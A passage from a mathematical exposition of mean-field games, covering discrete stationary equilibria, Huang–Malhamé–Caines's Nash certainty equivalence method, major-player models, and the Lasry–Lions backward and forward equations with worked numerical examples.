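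In a stationary equilibrium, individual players can change state as long as the distribution stays constant. In the epidemic above, suppose being infected costs 1 per period, keeping one's distance costs 0.25, and β is 0.8. There is then a stationary equilibrium in which 25% of people are infected and each susceptible person socialises with probability 2/3. In each period, 0.75 × 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.125 of the population becomes infected and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 recovers, so the infected share does not change.

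Socialising with probability 2/3 is a best response because a susceptible player is indifferent between socialising and keeping her distance. If she always keeps her distance, her total discounted cost is 0.25/(1 − 0.8) = 1.25. An infected player's cost v satisfies v = 1 + 0.8(0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5v), which gives v = 2.5. If a susceptible player socialises once and then behaves optimally, her expected cost is 0.8(0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 1.25) = 1.25, the same as for keeping her distance.

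This equilibrium does not describe the start of an epidemic. If 1% of people are infected and everyone follows the stationary policy, the share is about 1.2% one period later, not 25%. The policy is also not a best response when 1% are infected, because socialising for one period has an expected discounted cost of at most about 0.013, compared with 0.25 for keeping one's distance. An epidemic that starts at 1% therefore needs a time-varying equilibrium. The discounted stay-or-move game also needs one if everyone starts at L, because it has stationary equilibria with anything from 48.9% to 51.1% of players at R, but none with everyone at L.

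A stationary equilibrium can approximate part of a time-varying one. In *Discrete mean field games*, Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2009) consider a game that runs from time −M to time M, with a given starting distribution and final cost. As M grows, the distribution at time 0 approaches a stationary one exponentially fast, whatever the starting distribution and final cost. The theorem requires several conditions, including that crowding raises costs strongly enough, so it does not justify using the stationary solution for the middle of every long game.

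Their stationary equation has no discounting. Up to a change of sign in the constant, it is

ρ + u(x) = min over a of [ c(x, a, μ̄) + Σ_y p(y | x, a, μ̄) u(y) ],

with μ̄ reproducing itself under the minimising policy. The constant ρ is the cost that each additional period adds, which makes this the average-cost form of the equilibrium. Here u matters only through its differences between states, since adding the same number to every u(x) leaves the equation true.

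### What a policy can depend on

The policies so far depend on the time and the player's own state, and Guo and Laurière call them by their established name, *decentralised policies*. A player gains nothing by also watching the population, because the flow is not random and anyone who knows μ_0 and the common policy already knows μ_t. Saldi and colleagues prove that, against a given flow, no policy based on a player's history has a lower cost than the best policy based on her current state. They add that a mean-field equilibrium in decentralised policies is therefore a true Nash equilibrium among all policies, which does not follow when the number of players is finite.

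Watching the population becomes useful when the starting distribution may vary. Suppose a fraction r of players start at R in the one-period stay-or-move game, and that players may move either way for 0.2. If r is below 0.4, equilibrium requires players at L to move with probability

(0.4 − r)/(1 − r),

which brings the share at R up to 0.4. If r is between 0.4 and 0.6, nobody moves, and if it is above 0.6, some players at R move to L until 0.6 is left. When r = 0.2, the right probability is 0.25. Players who kept to the old value of 0.4 would put 52% at R, and those who had moved would pay 0.72 when they could have paid 0.48 by staying.

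A population-dependent policy is a single rule π_t(a | x, μ) that covers all starting distributions. It is also useful under common noise, when nobody can predict the flow exactly. Players still cannot use it to punish a deviation, because one player's deviation does not change μ and so does not change the others' actions.

Dianetti, Nendel and colleagues (2024), in *Pasting of Equilibria and Donsker-Type Results for Mean Field Games*, use this dependence on μ to build a long game's equilibrium from one-period games. They solve the last period for every possible starting distribution, and the resulting value function, which depends on both x and μ, becomes the final cost of the period before. In the stay-or-move game with two payments, suppose a fraction p between 0.4 and 0.6 is at R after the first period. Nobody moves in the second, so the remaining cost is 1 − p at L and p at R. Staying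 in the first period therefore costs 2(1 − p) in total, and moving costs 0.2 + 2p. Setting these equal gives p = 0.45, as before. The construction requires each one-period game to have only one equilibrium, because otherwise the final cost of the period before would be ambiguous.

### From anonymous sequential games to general state spaces

The model is older than its name. Jovanovic and Rosenthal (1986), in *Anonymous Sequential Games*, studied dynamic games with a continuum of players about two decades before Lasry and Lions, and a journal published their paper in 1988. Bergin and Bernhardt, in *Anonymous sequential games*, describe the model in terms of firms. Each firm has a characteristic, such as the quality of its technology, and chooses how much to produce and how much to spend on research. Its profit and its future technology depend on its competitors only through the joint distribution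 of characteristics and actions, which I will write here as τ_t(x, a) with states for characteristics. The next distribution is

μ_{t+1}(y) = Σ_x Σ_a τ_t(x, a) p(y | x, a, τ_t),

which is the forward recursion again. As in Mas-Colell's one-shot games, the unknown is the distribution τ_t instead of a policy. Where there are players in state x, the policy is the share of them who take each action, τ_t(x, a)/μ_t(x).

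Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists when the distribution evolves without randomness. Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) extended the result to shocks that hit the whole population, later called common noise, such as changes in demand or government policy. According to *Dynamic Population Games* (2021), Jovanovic and Rosenthal also introduced the stationary equilibrium and proved that it exists.

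Guo and Laurière credit Gomes and colleagues with the first study of mean-field games in discrete time and space, while Więcek points out that Jovanovic and Rosenthal published similar models much earlier, which attracted less attention. Both are right, because Gomes and colleagues were the first to apply the ideas of Lasry and Lions to this setting, partly to understand what happens when a computer divides time and space into steps.

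In the model of Gomes and colleagues, a player has no separate set of actions. She chooses the probabilities of her next state directly, and pays a cost that depends on her choice and on the distribution. They stress that a solution needs data at both ends, the initial distribution and the final cost, whereas ordinary control needs only the final cost to find the best policy. In their main example, a player in state x who chooses probabilities q(y) pays

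Σ_y q(y) [ c(x, y, μ) + ε ln q(y) + u(y) ], with ε > 0.

The logarithm penalises a player for concentrating on one destination, so her best response is unique, with q(y) proportional to exp(−(c(x, y, μ) + u(y))/ε). In the stay-or-move game, this changes the equilibrium share of movers from 0.4 to about 0.417 when ε = 0.1 and 0.467 when ε = 1. The penalty makes best responses easier to work with, but it also slightly changes the game whose equilibrium is found.

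Because players choose their own transitions, they affect one another only through costs. Doncel and colleagues consider this too narrow for epidemics, where the share of people infected changes a person's chance of falling ill, and for resources that are unavailable when full. In their model, players' actions have a limited effect on their transitions, which also depend on the population.

Saldi and colleagues had already moved from finite sets to general spaces of states and actions, such as a position on a line or a level of wealth, so the sums in the recursions become integrals. Costs are discounted, and the distribution affects both costs and transitions. Earlier work on countable state spaces had assumed that every time-independent policy has a distribution it leaves unchanged. Saldi and colleagues don't need this assumption because their equilibrium may vary over time. They show that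 an equilibrium exists by adapting Jovanovic and Rosenthal's method of looking for a fixed point among distributions over states and actions.

Papers from 2026 state the same definition in different forms. Guo and Laurière require optimality and consistency. They also define an approximate version, in which the policy only has to be within ε of optimal against its own flow, or equivalently have exploitability of at most ε. Makkar and colleagues leave the flow implicit and call a policy an equilibrium if it is a best response to itself, or equivalently if its exploitability is zero.

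Makkar and colleagues reduce how much of the distribution a player has to track by assuming that costs and transitions depend on it only through a short list of averages. In their example, drivers have 25 origin-destination pairs, with 16 routes for each, which makes 400 combinations of state and action. But the network has only 56 road segments, and a driver's travel time depends only on the traffic on the segments she uses. The 56 traffic loads can therefore replace the full distribution in the equilibrium conditions.

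## How did Huang, Malhamé and Caines arrive at the idea?

Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines came to mean-field games from control engineering, while working on how strongly a mobile phone should transmit. In the networks they studied, all the phones share one frequency band, so each phone's signal interferes with the others. If one phone raises its power, the base station receives it more clearly and the others less clearly. If they all do, the interference rises too and most of the benefit disappears.

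Huang, Caines and Malhamé (2003), in *Individual and Mass Behaviour in Large Population Stochastic Wireless Power Control Problems*, described each phone by its transmission power and its attenuation, which is how much its signal weakens on the way to the base station and fluctuates at random. The power the base station receives from each phone should stay close to a target, which rises with the average power received from all the phones. The model penalizes both missing the target and changing power abruptly.

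They first worked out how a central controller would minimise the total cost. In the solution, each phone adjusts its power based on its own power and a weighted sum of the other phones' powers, with weights that depend on every phone's attenuation. In a network of 1,000 phones, each phone would need 2,000 constantly changing numbers, which Huang and colleagues considered unrealistic.

The difficulty remains if each phone has its own cost function and we look for a Nash equilibrium, because an exact Nash strategy also depends, in general, on everyone's state. But the other phones affect it only through an average, which is nearly free of randomness in a large network. The 2003 paper proposed replacing that average with a fixed function of time.

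### A game that one can solve by hand

To develop the idea, they froze the attenuations. This leaves a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) game, which has linear movement, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. In a slightly simplified form, the state of player i follows

dX^i = (aX^i + α^i) dt + σ dW^i,

and she chooses α^i to minimise the expected value of

∫_0^∞ e^{−ρt} [ (X^i − z^i)² + r(α^i)² ] dt, where z^i = γ(average of the others' states + η).

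She tries to stay near a target z^i that moves with the crowd, and her effort α^i adds to her cost. She discounts later costs at rate ρ.

Now suppose the target is a known function of time, z(t). The problem then involves only one player, and control theory has a standard solution. In the paper's example, where a = 1, σ = 0.3, ρ = 0.5, r = 0.1, γ = 0.6 and η = 0.25, the best response is

α = c(t) − 4x, where c(t) = 10 ∫_t^∞ e^{−3.5(τ−t)} z(τ) dτ.

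The term c(t) adds up the future values of the target, with less weight on later ones. If the target is constant, the average state settles at about 0.952 times the target. It stays slightly below because a positive state tends to grow, and holding it down takes continual effort.

This average in turn determines the target, which should equal 0.6 × (average + 0.25). Most guesses fail this test:

| Guessed target | Long-run average state | Target that this average produces |
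|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.436 |
| 0.436 | 0.415 | 0.399 |
| 0.399 | 0.380 | 0.378 |
| 0.35 | 0.333 | 0.35 |

In the long run, only a target of 0.35 reproduces itself. If the average state starts at 0, the equilibrium target rises from 0.15 to 0.35, and c(t) rises from 0.63 to 1.

In the first three rows, each result becomes the next guess. Huang, Caines and Malhamé presented this procedure at a conference in 2004, in *Large-population cost-coupled LQG problems*. An imaginary "virtual agent" stands for the crowd and supplies a path for the target. The players respond to it, and their responses produce the next path. The researchers describe this as a calculation device that real players would not have to act out.

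The 2004 paper also lets players differ in a, the tendency of the state to grow by itself. Suppose half of them have a = 0 and half have a = 3, and the other numbers stay the same. If the target is a constant z, players with a = 0 settle at z on average, and players with a = 3 settle at 0.571z, because they have to counteract more growth. The population average is therefore 0.786z, and the target calculated from this average equals z when z ≈ 0.284. The two groups then average 0.284 and 0.162. If everyone had a = 0, both the target and the average would be 0.375, so the players with a = 3 change how the players with a = 0 behave.

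To compute this, a player needs to know what share of the population has each value of a, but not which player has which value. In the journal version, *Large-Population Cost-Coupled LQG Problems With Nonuniform Agents*, Huang, Caines and Malhamé (2007) start from a sequence of individual players and assume that these shares converge as the number of players grows. They point out that this avoids some of the measurability difficulties of a continuum of labelled players, such as the one Shapley raised with Schmeidler.

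The same equations describe firms that sell one product. Each firm aims for an output proportional to the price, the price falls as average output rises, and changing output is costly. Higher average output therefore lowers each firm's target, unlike in the phone example, where the target rises as the phones get louder.

### From averages to distributions

In the LQG game the target depends only on the average state, which obeys an equation of its own. The phones are harder to handle because the power received from a phone is its transmitted power multiplied by a random attenuation. The transmitted power depends on the attenuation, so the average received power depends on the joint distribution of the two. The 2003 paper shows that any solution of the resulting equations would be an approximate equilibrium, but leaves open whether a solution exists. As a next step, it suggests tracking the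 joint distribution with a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes over time.

Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, made the whole distribution the unknown. Their game has N players, each with a state on a line and an action from a bounded interval. The players belong to K classes, and the state of a player i in class k follows

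dX^i = (1/N) Σ_j f_k(X^i, α^i, X^j) dt + σ dW^i.

She minimises the expected value of

∫_0^T (1/N) Σ_j L(X^i, α^i, X^j) dt.

So the drift and the cost are both averages of pairwise terms, one for each player j. For example, if f(x, α, y) = α + y − x, the average is the player's own action plus a pull toward the mean position, like the pull on Lacker's particles.

The classes may differ in f_k and in their starting distributions, but they share the same cost function L and the same noise level σ. As N grows, the share of players in class k approaches a fixed proportion π_k (a number here, not a policy). The sum over players then becomes a sum over classes:

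f_k[x, α, μ_t] = Σ_j π_j ∫ f_k(x, α, y) μ^j_t(dy),

where μ^j_t is the distribution of class j at time t. The cost L[x, α, μ_t] has the same form.

Each class is homogeneous, so one representative player per class is enough. The classes affect a player only through the mixture Σ_j π_j μ^j_t, so she can't respond to other players according to their class. The multi-population games that Laurière describes remove this restriction. Each population has its own drift, noise level and costs, and the drift and costs can depend on each of the K distributions separately. Such a model can include a toll that only lorries pay, or predators that look for prey and ignore other predators.

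### Nash certainty equivalence

Huang, Malhamé and Caines called their method the Nash certainty equivalence methodology. In control theory, certainty equivalence means acting on an estimate as if it were exact, and here each player acts as if the random behaviour of the crowd were a known function of time. For the 2006 model the method has four steps:

1. Postulate a population flow for each class, (μ^1_t, …, μ^K_t), for all times from 0 to T.
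2. Solve the control problem of one player from each class, treating these flows as given. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of the backward recursion, gives her value function. From it she obtains a feedback law φ_k(t, x), which specifies her action at each time in each state.
3. Put the feedback laws into the equations of motion. The result is K coupled McKean–Vlasov equations, dX^k = f_k[X^k, φ_k(t, X^k), μ_t] dt + σ dW^k, in which μ^k_t is the distribution of X^k itself.
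4. Require the flows that come out to equal the flows postulated at the start.

Step 3 uses the postulated flows only through the feedback laws. For example, if all drivers expect a jam and stay home, the roads are empty, and the equations of motion must use the empty roads instead of the expected jam.

Huang and colleagues express the method with two maps. The best response map Γ takes the postulated flows to the feedback laws (φ_1, …, φ_K). They explain the name by treating the flows as the move of a virtual opponent, to which each law is the best reply. The measure-flow inducing map, written Γ̄ here, takes feedback laws to the flows they generate. The flows are in equilibrium if

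Γ̄(Γ(μ)) = μ,

that is, if μ is a fixed point of the composition of the two maps. In the LQG example, Γ turns a path for the target into the function c(t), and Γ̄ turns c(t) into the path that the players actually produce. The certainty equivalence *principle* is the property that such a fixed point exists. The 2006 paper proves that there is exactly one if the composition is a strong enough contraction, which means that it brings any two candidate flows closer together.

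For Γ to be a map, each flow must have only one best response. The stay-or-move game fails this requirement because both actions cost the same at its equilibrium. The 2006 paper rules out ties by assuming that the best action is always unique and does not change abruptly with the state, so nobody randomises in its equilibria. This assumption holds, for example, when the drift is linear in the action and the cost is quadratic in it. The paper also assumes that f_k and L are bounded, which excludes the LQG games, so the theorems on those games remain separate results.

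In *Nash Certainty Equivalence in Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, a conference paper from December 2006, Huang, Malhamé and Caines warn that a player should not choose her action with its effect on μ in mind, even though μ, the distribution of her own state, appears in the equation of motion. Taking that effect into account would be solving the planner's problem, mean-field control.

The same paper compares the method with the physics of interacting particles. Both follow a single typical individual and require the distribution of its state to match the distribution that acts on it. But unlike a particle, a player also responds to the crowd's future distribution, which enters the LQG example through the integral in c(t).

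### What each player has to know

Caines (2009), in *Recent Results in Large Population Mean Field Stochastic Dynamic Control Theory*, says that with a large population "any other individual agent becomes invisible". The strategies are decentralised, like the policies in the discrete-time model. In the LQG example a player needs only x and c(t), and she can compute c(t) before the game begins. Her rule is the same whether there are a thousand players or a million.

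A player loses little by ignoring the others' individual states. For LQG games with identical players, the December 2006 paper also computes the exact Nash strategies, which use everybody's state, and finds that they become equivalent to the decentralised ones as the population grows. When players have different parameters, Huang and colleagues consider the exact computation difficult if not impossible, but the decentralised method still works.

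The equilibrium is still not what a planner would choose. In the 2003 example, the cost per player under the decentralised rule differs from the cost under central control by an amount of order γ², which is close to zero when the players' targets depend only weakly on the crowd.

To compute the function in advance, a player must know the proportions of the classes, how each class moves and where it starts. She also needs confidence in the other players, and the LQG papers assume that each player minimises her own cost and expects the others to do the same. Huang and colleagues use this assumption to explain why players would arrive at the fixed point, but their theorems do not rely on it.

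A player with wrong statistics about the population responds to a wrong prediction of the crowd. In the example with two groups, suppose one player with a = 0 believes that everyone has a = 0. She settles around 0.375 when the real target is 0.284, which raises her long-run cost per unit of time from about 0.029 to 0.037. The 2004 paper suggests that such a player might notice her mistake from the difference between the crowd she predicted and the one she observes. But then she has to observe the crowd, which the decentralised rule was meant to make unnecessary.

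A player also needs to know the time. In *The Nash Certainty Equivalence Principle and McKean-Vlasov Systems*, Huang, Caines and Malhamé study a player who joins a game already in progress without knowing when it began. While the crowd is still approaching its long-run state, she can't tell which value of c(t) applies to her.

### A player too large to ignore

The method assumes that each player has a negligible effect on the others, which is false in an electricity market with one large utility and many households. In 2010, Huang extended the LQG game to include a "major" player alongside many "minor" ones. Nourian and Caines did the same for nonlinear games in *ε-Nash Mean Field Game Theory for Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2012).

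With a major player, the population flow remains random even in the limit of infinitely many minor players. The households' individual shocks average out, but a breakdown at the utility affects all households at once, so nobody can compute the flow in advance as a function of time. In Nourian and Caines's model, a minor player's feedback law depends on her own state and on the random shocks that have hit the major player so far. The equilibrium is a fixed point among random flows, and the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations are random too.

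The two kinds of player also face different optimality conditions. Once the major player's strategy is fixed, a minor player solves an ordinary mean-field game and takes the population flow as given. *Lipschitz solutions to mean field games with a major player and applications* (2026) points out that the major player can't do this, because her decisions affect every minor player and so change the flow. Suppose each household's rule is to use less electricity when the price is high. A utility considering a price increase has to account for the resulting drop in demand, even though the rule stays the same. Laurière distinguishes this from a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy first and the crowd then finds its equilibrium in response. In that game, the households would choose a new rule.

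Researchers have since developed several other ways to solve games with a major player. According to *LQG Mean Field Games with a Major Agent* (2020), the main methods give the same solution in the LQG case. For nonlinear games, Nourian and Caines show that the limiting strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the finite game only when the major player affects the minor players' costs but not their movements.

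## Which equations did Lasry and Lions write down?

Lasry and Lions presented their theory in two short French notes, then in a longer survey in English. In *Jeux à champ moyen. I*, Lasry and Lions (2006) propose a general way to model games with a very large number of players. They start from Nash equilibria among N players, each of whom minimises her long-run average cost, and prove that these equilibria lead to a system of coupled differential equations as N grows. They also prove that the solution is unique under general conditions, and work out what happens to the equations when the noise in the players' movements vanishes. In *Jeux à champ moyen. II*, Lasry and Lions (2006) turn to games that end at a fixed time, give existence and uniqueness results, and interpret the equations as the solution of a single control problem.

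The 2007 survey, based on lectures that Lions gave in Kyoto, contains three examples from economics and finance. One is the general game with many players. Another is a model of how buyers and sellers form a price, in which someone who has just bought returns as a seller at a higher price. The third concerns how investors' trading affects volatility, the size of a price's random fluctuations. Cardaliaguet (2012), in *Optimal Control and Mean Field Games (Part 1)*, lists these market problems among the motivations of Lasry and Lions, whereas Huang, Malhamé and Caines had started from wireless power control.

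Lasry and Lions took exact equilibria of the finite game and asked what they converge to as the number of players grows, whereas Huang, Malhamé and Caines started from an infinite population and asked how close its equilibrium strategies come to an equilibrium of the finite game. Lasry and Lions also described the crowd by an equation for its density, while Huang and colleagues followed one typical player's random path with a McKean–Vlasov equation. For the same game, the two descriptions have the same equilibria.

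Taking the limit greatly simplifies the problem. When N players can observe one another's positions, Cardaliaguet and Delarue obtain an equilibrium from N coupled equations, one for each player's value function, which depends on the positions of all N players. For 100 players on a line, there are 100 unknown functions of 100 positions and time. The limit has only two unknown functions, the representative player's value function u_t(x) and the population density μ_t(x), each of one position and time.

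### The backward equation

The standard example has a player whose position follows

dX = α dt + √2 dB,

where B is a Brownian motion and the factor √2 only makes the later formulas shorter. She takes the population flow (μ_t) as given and chooses her velocity α to minimise the expected value of

∫_0^T [ ½|α|² + F(X, μ_t) ] dt + G(X_T, μ_T).

The term ½|α|² is the cost of moving fast. F is the cost per unit of time of being at X when the population distribution is μ_t, and G is a cost that depends on where she and the others finish. If players dislike crowds, F might be the density of the population around X.

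In one dimension, Du is the slope of u and Δu is its second derivative. In several dimensions, Du is the gradient, the vector of slopes along each axis, and Δu is the sum of the second derivatives along those axes.

The equation for u comes from the backward recursion of the discrete-time game, applied to a very short time step h. Suppose the player is at x and uses velocity a during the step. She pays about (½|a|² + F)h and moves by ah plus a random amount, whose variance in each direction is 2h. Her expected remaining cost after the step is then approximately

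u_t(x) + h(∂_t u + a·Du + Δu).

The term Δu accounts for the noise. Where u is a straight line, random moves to the left and right don't change the average value of u. Where u curves upward, as at the bottom of a valley, they raise the average, and where it curves downward, they lower it.

The best velocity minimises the sum of what she pays during the step and what remains afterwards. Subtracting u_t(x) from both sides and dividing by h gives

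0 = ∂_t u + Δu + F + min over a of [ ½|a|² + a·Du ].

The bracket equals ½|a + Du|² − ½|Du|², so its minimum is −½|Du|², which the player achieves with a = −Du. She moves in the direction that lowers her future cost fastest, and moves faster where the slope is steeper. If the slope is 3, she moves at velocity −3. This costs 4.5 per unit of time but lowers her future cost at a rate of 9, a net saving of 4.5.

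With these terms collected, the result is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

−∂_t u − Δu + ½|Du|² = F(x, μ_t).

The equation for u is easier to interpret in the form −∂_t u = F + Δu − ½|Du|². The left side is the rate at which the remaining cost at a fixed place falls as the end approaches. The right side is the crowding cost F at that place, plus the effect of noise Δu, minus the net saving ½|Du|² from moving optimally.

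### The forward equation

Now suppose all the players use α = −Du. If their starting positions and their noises are independent, the population distribution at time t is the probability distribution of one player's position. Cardaliaguet derives its equation by following the average of an arbitrary smooth function φ that vanishes outside a bounded region. By the same short-step calculation as before, this average changes at the rate

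∫ (Δφ − Du·Dφ) μ_t dx.

Integration by parts moves the derivatives from φ to μ_t and Du, which turns the integral into ∫ φ (Δμ_t + div(μ_t Du)) dx. This has to equal ∫ φ ∂_tμ_t dx for every φ, so the density satisfies the Fokker–Planck equation

∂_t μ − Δμ − div(μ Du) = 0.

The divergence, written div, measures how much more flows out of a small region than into it. Players at x move with velocity −Du, so the flow of players there is −μ Du. The term div(μ Du) is therefore the net rate at which deliberate movement brings players in. The term Δμ is the effect of noise, which carries players from dense places to sparse ones, the way heat spreads through a metal bar.

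In equilibrium the flow that these movements generate is also the one that enters F and G, so Lasry and Lions use one symbol for both. This gives the mean-field game system:

−∂_t u − Δu + ½|Du|² = F(x, μ_t),

∂_t μ − Δμ − div(μ Du) = 0,

μ_0 given, u_T(x) = G(x, μ_T).

The first equation expresses the optimality condition from the discrete-time definition, and the second expresses consistency.

### Data at both ends

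The players' starting distribution fixes μ at time 0, and the terminal cost fixes u at time T as a function of μ_T. Ryzhik, a mathematician at Stanford, stresses that the system is therefore not a Cauchy problem, in which one knows everything at one moment and computes the rest from there.

Each equation is manageable when the other unknown is known. For a given flow, the substitution w = e^{−u/2}, known as the Hopf–Cole transform, turns the backward equation into a linear one,

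−∂_t w − Δw = −½F w,

and for a given u the forward equation is already linear. But the backward equation contains μ_t at every time, and its final condition contains μ_T, while the forward equation contains Du at every time. To compute u one needs the whole future of the crowd, and to compute where the crowd goes one needs u.

Because of the noise, one can't in practice solve the system by guessing u_0, running both equations forward from time 0, and adjusting the guess until u_T equals G. Over one unit of time, diffusion shrinks a ripple of the form cos(3x) in the density by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100. The backward equation smooths u in the same way, but from time T back to time 0. Running it forward would therefore multiply an error of that shape by about 8,100 over the same time, and finer ripples would grow much faster. For the same reason, one can't run the Fokker–Planck equation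 backward from a guess at the final crowd.

### Why α = −Du is optimal

The derivation of the backward equation was informal, because it assumed that the value function has all the derivatives in it. The argument becomes rigorous in the other direction. Suppose u is a smooth solution of the backward equation for a given flow, with a bounded gradient, and let the player use any control α whatever. Itô's formula, the version of the chain rule for functions of a randomly moving point, gives

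du_t(X_t) = (∂_t u + α·Du + Δu) dt + √2 Du·dB.

The last term has mean zero. Integrating from 0 to T, taking expectations and using u_T = G, we get

E[G(X_T, μ_T)] = E[u_0(X_0)] + E ∫_0^T (∂_t u + α·Du + Δu) dt.

The backward equation lets us replace ∂_t u + Δu with ½|Du|² − F. Now add the expected running cost, E ∫ (½|α|² + F) dt, to both sides. F cancels on the right, the remaining terms form a perfect square, and the left side becomes the player's total cost J(α):

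J(α) = E[u_0(X_0)] + ½ E ∫_0^T |α_t + Du_t(X_t)|² dt.

The last term is never negative and is zero when α_t = −Du_t(X_t). So this control is optimal, and the lowest expected cost starting from x is u_0(x).

The identity also gives the loss from any mistake. A player on a line who always moves 0.1 faster than she should loses ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 per unit of time. If u is the value function against the flow that a policy generates, the last term of the identity is that policy's exploitability. In discrete time, exploitability is likewise a sum of the losses at each step.

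The proof needs a smooth u, which Cardaliaguet notes is available only under strong assumptions. Noise helps by smoothing out corners in u. Without noise, a corner can form where a player is midway between two equally good exits. Her remaining cost is highest there, and the slope of u jumps from positive to negative, so −Du is undefined at the point where she has to choose. Mathematicians then use a weaker kind of solution, called a viscosity solution, which still determines the value function uniquely.

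### An example that one can solve

Suppose players on a line follow dX = α dt + σ dW and pay

∫_0^T ½α² dt + (c/2)(X_T − s·m_T)²,

where m_T is the population's mean position at time T. Each player wants to finish near s times that mean. With s = 1 she wants to be where the others are on average, and with s = 0 she ignores them and aims for 0. The number c measures how much she cares.

Let every player guess that the final mean will be z. The backward equation is then

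−∂_t u − (σ²/2)u″ + ½(u′)² = 0, with u_T(x) = (c/2)(x − sz)².

A solution has the form u = ½k(t)(x − sz)² + l(t). Substituting this and comparing the coefficients of (x − sz)² gives k′ = k² with k(T) = c, so

k(t) = c/(1 + c(T − t)).

The remaining terms give l(t) = (σ²/2) ln(1 + c(T − t)), which is the cost of the noise that she will still meet. The optimal control is

α = −u′ = −c(x − sz)/(1 + c(T − t)).

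She heads for the target sz, and corrects a given distance more forcefully when little time is left.

For the forward equation we mainly need the mean m(t), which satisfies m′ = −k(t)(m − sz). Its distance from the target shrinks in proportion to 1 + c(T − t), and at the end

m_T = (m_0 + cTs·z)/(1 + cT).

This is the final mean that a guess of z produces. Setting it equal to z gives the equilibrium

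m_T = m_0/(1 + cT(1 − s)).

With c = T = m_0 = 1 and s = 1/2, a guess of 1 produces a mean of 0.75, so it is wrong. A guess of 2/3 produces 2/3. In equilibrium the target is 1/3, and the mean moves from 1 to 2/3 at a constant speed of 1/3. Other values of s give other equilibria:

| s | What each player aims for | Final mean in equilibrium | Target in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | the mirror image of the mean | 0.33 | −0.33 |
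| 0 | the point 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | half the mean | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | the mean itself | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | one and a half times the mean | 2 | 3 |

At s = 2 the formula divides by zero, because every guess z produces a mean of z + ½, and no equilibrium exists.

The noise σ affects the spread of the players, although it does not appear in the formula for m_T. In the example with s = 1/2, if all players start at 1 and σ = 1, their final positions have a normal distribution with mean 2/3 and variance 1/2. If nobody controlled her position, the variance would be 1.

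Each player's cost in this equilibrium is u_0(1) = 1/9 + ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.458. A player who did nothing would finish at an average position of 1 with variance 1, for a cost of ½(4/9 + 1) ≈ 0.722. The identity for J(α) gives the same difference, 0.264, when α = 0.

A planner choosing one policy for everybody would want the mean to end at 0.8 instead of 2/3, because players who move toward the target also lower the target for the others, who then have further to go.

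### More general costs

To allow other costs and other kinds of movement, Lasry and Lions replace ½|Du|² − F with a function called the Hamiltonian. If a player who takes action a has drift b(x, a, μ) and pays L(x, a, μ) per unit of time, it is

H(x, p, μ) = max over a of [ −L(x, a, μ) − p·b(x, a, μ) ].

Here p stands for Du, the marginal cost of being a little further along. The system becomes

−∂_t u − Δu + H(x, Du, μ_t) = 0,

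∂_t μ − Δμ − div(μ D_pH(x, Du, μ_t)) = 0,

with the same boundary conditions, where D_pH is the gradient of H in p. If the best action is unique, the resulting drift is −D_pH. This follows from the envelope theorem: when p changes slightly, the change in the best action has no first-order effect on the maximum, so only the direct effect, −b, remains. In the standard example b = a and L = ½|a|² + F, which gives H = ½|p|² − F and the drift −p.

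Suppose instead that moving through a dense crowd is harder, so that L = ½(1 + μ(x))|a|², where μ(x) is the density at x. Then H = |p|²/(2(1 + μ(x))), and the best velocity is −p/(1 + μ(x)). For the same p, players move half as fast where the density is 1 as they would through empty space.

In some models the players affect one another through their actions instead of their positions. Cardaliaguet solves a toy example in which a continuum of investors have to sell an asset by time T. An investor who trades at speed α pays κα² per unit of time in trading costs, and the price drifts at θ times the average trading speed. Selling counts as negative speed, so when everyone sells, the price falls. The average amount that investors still hold, E(t), satisfies

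2κE″ + θE′ − 2φE = 0,

where φ is a penalty for holding the asset. As in the general system, there is one condition at each end, since E(0) is known and a cost on unsold stock determines the condition at T.

If φ = 0, T = 1 and the cost of unsold stock is so high that everyone sells everything, investors would sell at a constant rate without price impact. With θ = 2κ, they instead sell 62% of their stock by halfway, because each wants to sell before the others push the price down. If they all start with the same amount, selling early doesn't raise their revenue before trading costs, because that revenue depends only on the total amount sold. But their trading costs are about 8% higher than at a constant rate.

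### The stationary system

The first note of 2006 concerns players who minimise their long-run average cost. When the end is far away, the value function is approximately ρ(T − t) + u(x), where ρ is the average cost per unit of time, as in the stationary equation of Gomes and colleagues. Putting this into the system gives

ρ − Δu + ½|Du|² = F(x, μ),

−Δμ − div(μ Du) = 0.

The unknowns are the number ρ, the function u and the density μ. Neither equation contains time, so there are no initial or final conditions. Instead, μ must have total mass one, and a further condition, for example that u has average zero, fixes the additive constant in u.

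The second equation has an explicit solution, with μ(x) proportional to e^{−u(x)}. For this density, Dμ = −μ Du, so div(μ Du) = −Δμ and the two terms cancel. Players are therefore concentrated where u is low.

Suppose players on a line have the cost F = x²/2 and do not interact. Then u = x²/2 up to a constant, ρ = 1, and the population is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the players also dislike crowds, so that F = x²/2 + ln μ(x), we can try u = ax²/2, for which ln μ(x) is −ax²/2 plus a constant. Comparing the coefficients of x² gives a² + a = 1, so a ≈ 0.618. The population is still normally distributed, but its variance rises to 1/a ≈ 1.618.

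The stationary system also has a direct connection with physics. Let w = e^{−u/2}, scaled so that μ = w². The two equations then reduce to one:

−2Δw + F(x, w²)w = ρw.

If F(x, μ) is the average over the population of some pairwise cost φ(x, y), this has the form of the Hartree equation of quantum mechanics, in which each particle moves in the average field of all the others. The average cost ρ takes the place of the energy. In *Résumé annuel 2006-2007*, a summary of his lectures at the Collège de France, Lions (2007) lists Hartree equations among the special cases of the theory, along with the Euler equations of fluid mechanics, the Vlasov and Boltzmann equations for gases and plasmas, and optimal transport. He argues that "mean field" is more than an analogy because the theory contains the classical mean-field theories.

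### One controller instead of many players

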